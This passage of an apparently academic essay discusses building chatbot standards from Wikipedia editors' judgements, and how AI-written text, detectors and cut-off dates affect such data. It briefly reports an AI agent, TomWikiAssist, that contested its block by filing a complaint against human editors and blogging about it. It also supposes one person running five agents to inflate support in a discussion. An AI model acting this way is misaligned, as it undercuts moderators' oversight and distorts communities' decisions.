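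Zent and colleagues come closest to this objection when they discuss logistics. They say that communities want conflicting things and may express them in forms that are hard to combine, such as a written constitution from one and a set of examples from another. They leave the question of how to fit these into a general model to future work.

But better engineering wouldn't remove the objection. Members of one online support group for people with diabetes often value a range of opinions over consensus, while Wikipedia's editors have to settle on one text. Each approach is sensible for the group that chose it, but neither group has the authority to choose for a user outside both.

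The best reply is that everyone else who might set the standard has the same problem. The public didn't elect the paid raters who compare chatbot answers or the company employees who write a model's guidelines. Wikipedia's editors at least give their reasons in public, where others can challenge them.

That is a good reason to learn from the archive as the work of experienced practitioners, but it doesn't give the editors authority to make rules for everyone else. A developer can teach a model to check sources as Carla did because checking sources works no matter who does it, but four editors' preference for "in captivity" doesn't justify having a chatbot use the phrase with everyone. This objection is weakest for a tool that only Wikipedia's editors use, such as one that helps them find biased wording.

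### Asking editors directly

A developer can also ask editors what a model should do. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, did this with a Nordic online encyclopedia that has professional editors and was developing a chatbot to answer questions from its articles. In a first workshop, the editors worried about outdated articles and about a tone too academic for young readers, but they struggled to turn this into rules. The second workshop gave them real work to do:

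1. Four senior editors received 20 real questions with the chatbot's answers. Each chose three answers and edited them before the meeting.
2. They explained their changes, and the group turned the reasons into a list of values and rules.
3. They discussed contradictions in the list until they had resolved them or decided which rule took priority.
4. They criticised four answers that the researchers had made deliberately unsuitable, including one full of emojis. Every change now had to follow from a rule on the list, or they had to revise the list.
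5. They ranked the rules by how valuable each was and how much work it would take to build in.

In one of the real exchanges, a user asked about train departures, and the chatbot gave a history of the stations before stating that it wasn't suited to the question. The editors wanted the conclusion first. Another answer, about a form of neurodivergence, was accurate but left out context that would have kept it from reinforcing a prejudice. The editors wanted that answer longer, and one said, "you have to consider the chatbot to be part of the encyclopedia".

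The unsuitable answers helped the editors state standards they hadn't managed to put into words. They rejected anything chatty or condescending and didn't want the chatbot to address readers directly. The final list had five values, such as "Do not talk down to the reader", and twelve rules. The developers then replaced the conversational format with an impersonal summary followed by details.

This method avoids several problems of mining an archive, because the editors knew what their judgements were for, gave reasons and could revise the result. The border objection is also weaker here, because the chatbot represents an encyclopedia whose content these editors are responsible for.

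But Enni and colleagues don't report whether the new chatbot follows the rules reliably or whether readers prefer it. They acknowledge that the editors had influence but not power, since management owned the project and could override the list. Readers took no part. The rules are mostly about style. Under one of them, the chatbot must avoid "normative or emotional judgments", which would stop it from condemning the marine park. But the rule doesn't settle Ana and Ben's disagreement about whether "captivity" is such a judgement. To find out, the researchers would have to give the editors contested answers to work on.

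### New rules on AI text

Wikipedia's archive is also changing as editors respond to AI-written text. On 20 March 2026 the English edition banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content, by a vote of 44 to 2 according to Enni and colleagues. The previous guideline only barred generating new articles from scratch, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors may still use a model to translate, or to suggest improvements to their own writing if it adds no content. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said reports about AI had left editors "overwhelmed".

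Editors now make some reverts to enforce the ban. Under Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, they can undo a series of edits without reviewing each one if the person who made them has a history of using AI and certain other conditions hold. *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026) reports that in August 2026 editors also widened the rules for deleting pages without a discussion to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". A program that treats every revert as a disagreement about wording would mistake these reverts for hundreds of disputes. Developers can filter out many of them, because the guideline asks editors to link to it in their edit summaries.

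The rules for talk pages leave more room for judgement. According to Wikipedia's information page, editors shouldn't have a model write their comments, because comments that don't represent a real person's thoughts aren't useful in a discussion. Other editors may strike out or collapse comments that are obviously AI-written, and may block someone who keeps posting them. But people may use a model to check the grammar of comments that express their own ideas. The German edition is stricter. In February 2026 its editors voted 208 to 108 for a ban that covers discussion pages as well as articles, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

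These rules assume that a person is posting the text, which is no longer always true. TomWikiAssist, an AI agent, wrote articles on subjects such as "Constitutional AI", a method for training models. Editors identified it in early March 2026, before the new ban, and blocked it indefinitely. They also discussed how to handle it at length on its talk page, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*. The agent filed a complaint about human editors' conduct and blogged about the block, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. A collection of conduct disputes from 2026 may therefore include a complaint filed by an AI agent.

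### Whose AI text goes unnoticed

Most AI-written text is harder to spot, especially when an experienced editor has revised it. *LLMs in Wikipedia* (Zhou, Cho and Terveen, 2025) reports interviews, conducted before the 2026 ban, with 16 editors who had used language models. Newcomers said other editors quickly identified and rejected their AI text. One got a message as soon as he posted a draft.

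Experienced editors mostly had no trouble using AI. One said that nobody had noticed his use of it, because he edited the output heavily. Another was praised for copyediting a section better than its author had ever seen, and told the interviewers that ChatGPT had done it. Text written without AI sometimes drew suspicion too, and an editor with 20 years' experience said that a false accusation had "infuriated" him.

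Sixteen volunteers are too few to show how common any of this is, and they talked mostly about articles, not talk-page arguments. But if the same pattern holds on talk pages, deleting the AI text that editors notice would remove mainly newcomers' contributions and leave AI text from experienced editors, who already dominate the archive.

### What AI-written comments do to the evidence

An AI-written comment can be useful evidence. If Elif writes a comment in Turkish and a model translates it, the opinion is still Elif's. A developer could use it to count opinions but shouldn't use it to teach a model how people write. If Dev instead pastes the thread into a chatbot and posts whatever it recommends, the comment may not record any human judgement.

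Agents could distort the count much more. Suppose Finn runs five agents that all argue for "in captivity". The record would show nine accounts in favour and two against, or 82 per cent support, but the people would still be split four to two, or 67 per cent. A soft label made from the record would be wrong, and a prediction of the outcome made from it would also be wrong if the closer ignored the agents.

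AI comments would also make tests circular. If models had written some of the "human" comments in Fucci and colleagues' comparison, the measured difference between models and editors would shrink even though the models hadn't improved. A developer who trained a model on such threads would teach it to argue like earlier models, and to copy any tendency they had to agree too easily.

Recovering deleted comments, as Hua and colleagues did, may also restore AI-written text that editors removed from recent threads. A developer should therefore keep the record of who removed each comment and why.

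### Cut-off dates and detectors

The simplest precaution against AI-written comments is to use only old ones. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal treats edits from before 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as very unlikely to be AI-generated. Im's collection of RfCs and the Wikipedia Neutrality Corpus both end before that date. But this cut-off excludes the whole argument over the title "Gaza genocide" and any change since then in what editors consider fair.

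Using only disputes from before ChatGPT also conflicts with the main precaution against memorised answers, which is to test a model on disputes that began after its training data ends. The training data of a model released in 2026 runs past ChatGPT's release, so no dispute can meet both conditions.

Software that detects AI text could help with newer threads, but it is much less accurate on realistic edits than on whole articles. Quaremba and colleagues tested four ready-made detectors on English text, half written by humans and half by GPT-4o, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. All four were right more than 93 per cent of the time when GPT-4o had written a Wikipedia article on a given subject. They were right only 47 to 73 per cent of the time when it had done tasks that editors request more often, such as continuing a paragraph, summarising an article or making a biased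 sentence neutral.

Detectors trained on these tasks did better, averaging about 80 to 92 per cent on passages of a paragraph or more, but they averaged only 64 per cent on single English sentences rewritten for neutrality. Quaremba and colleagues didn't test talk-page comments, but many are only a sentence or two long, so they would probably be hard to classify too.

The consequences of these errors depend on how common AI text is. Suppose models wrote 50 of 1,000 comments, and a detector is right 80 per cent of the time about both human and AI comments:

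| Who wrote the comment | Flagged as AI | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A model (50) | 40 | 10 |
| A person (950) | 190 | 760 |

Only 40 of the 230 flagged comments, or 17 per cent, are AI-written, which is far too few to justify accusing anyone. Removing the flagged comments might be acceptable for cleaning a training set, because it cuts the share of AI text from 5 per cent to 1.3 per cent. But it would also remove 190 human comments, and these wouldn't be a random selection. Heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports a warning in the English guideline that some people naturally write like language models, and the data would lose those people's comments.

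Some detectors produce fewer false positives. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that Wiki Education used one called Pangram to check 3,078 articles from its programmes. Pangram flagged 178, none of them from before ChatGPT's release. This is encouraging, but a comment gives a detector much less text to analyse than a whole article does.

For testing new models, collecting new arguments is probably safer than filtering recent threads. Researchers could recruit people who agree to this use of their words and have them argue in supervised sessions without access to a chatbot. That would address both consent and AI-written text. But it would cost far more than downloading Wikipedia, and the participants would have no article of their own to defend.
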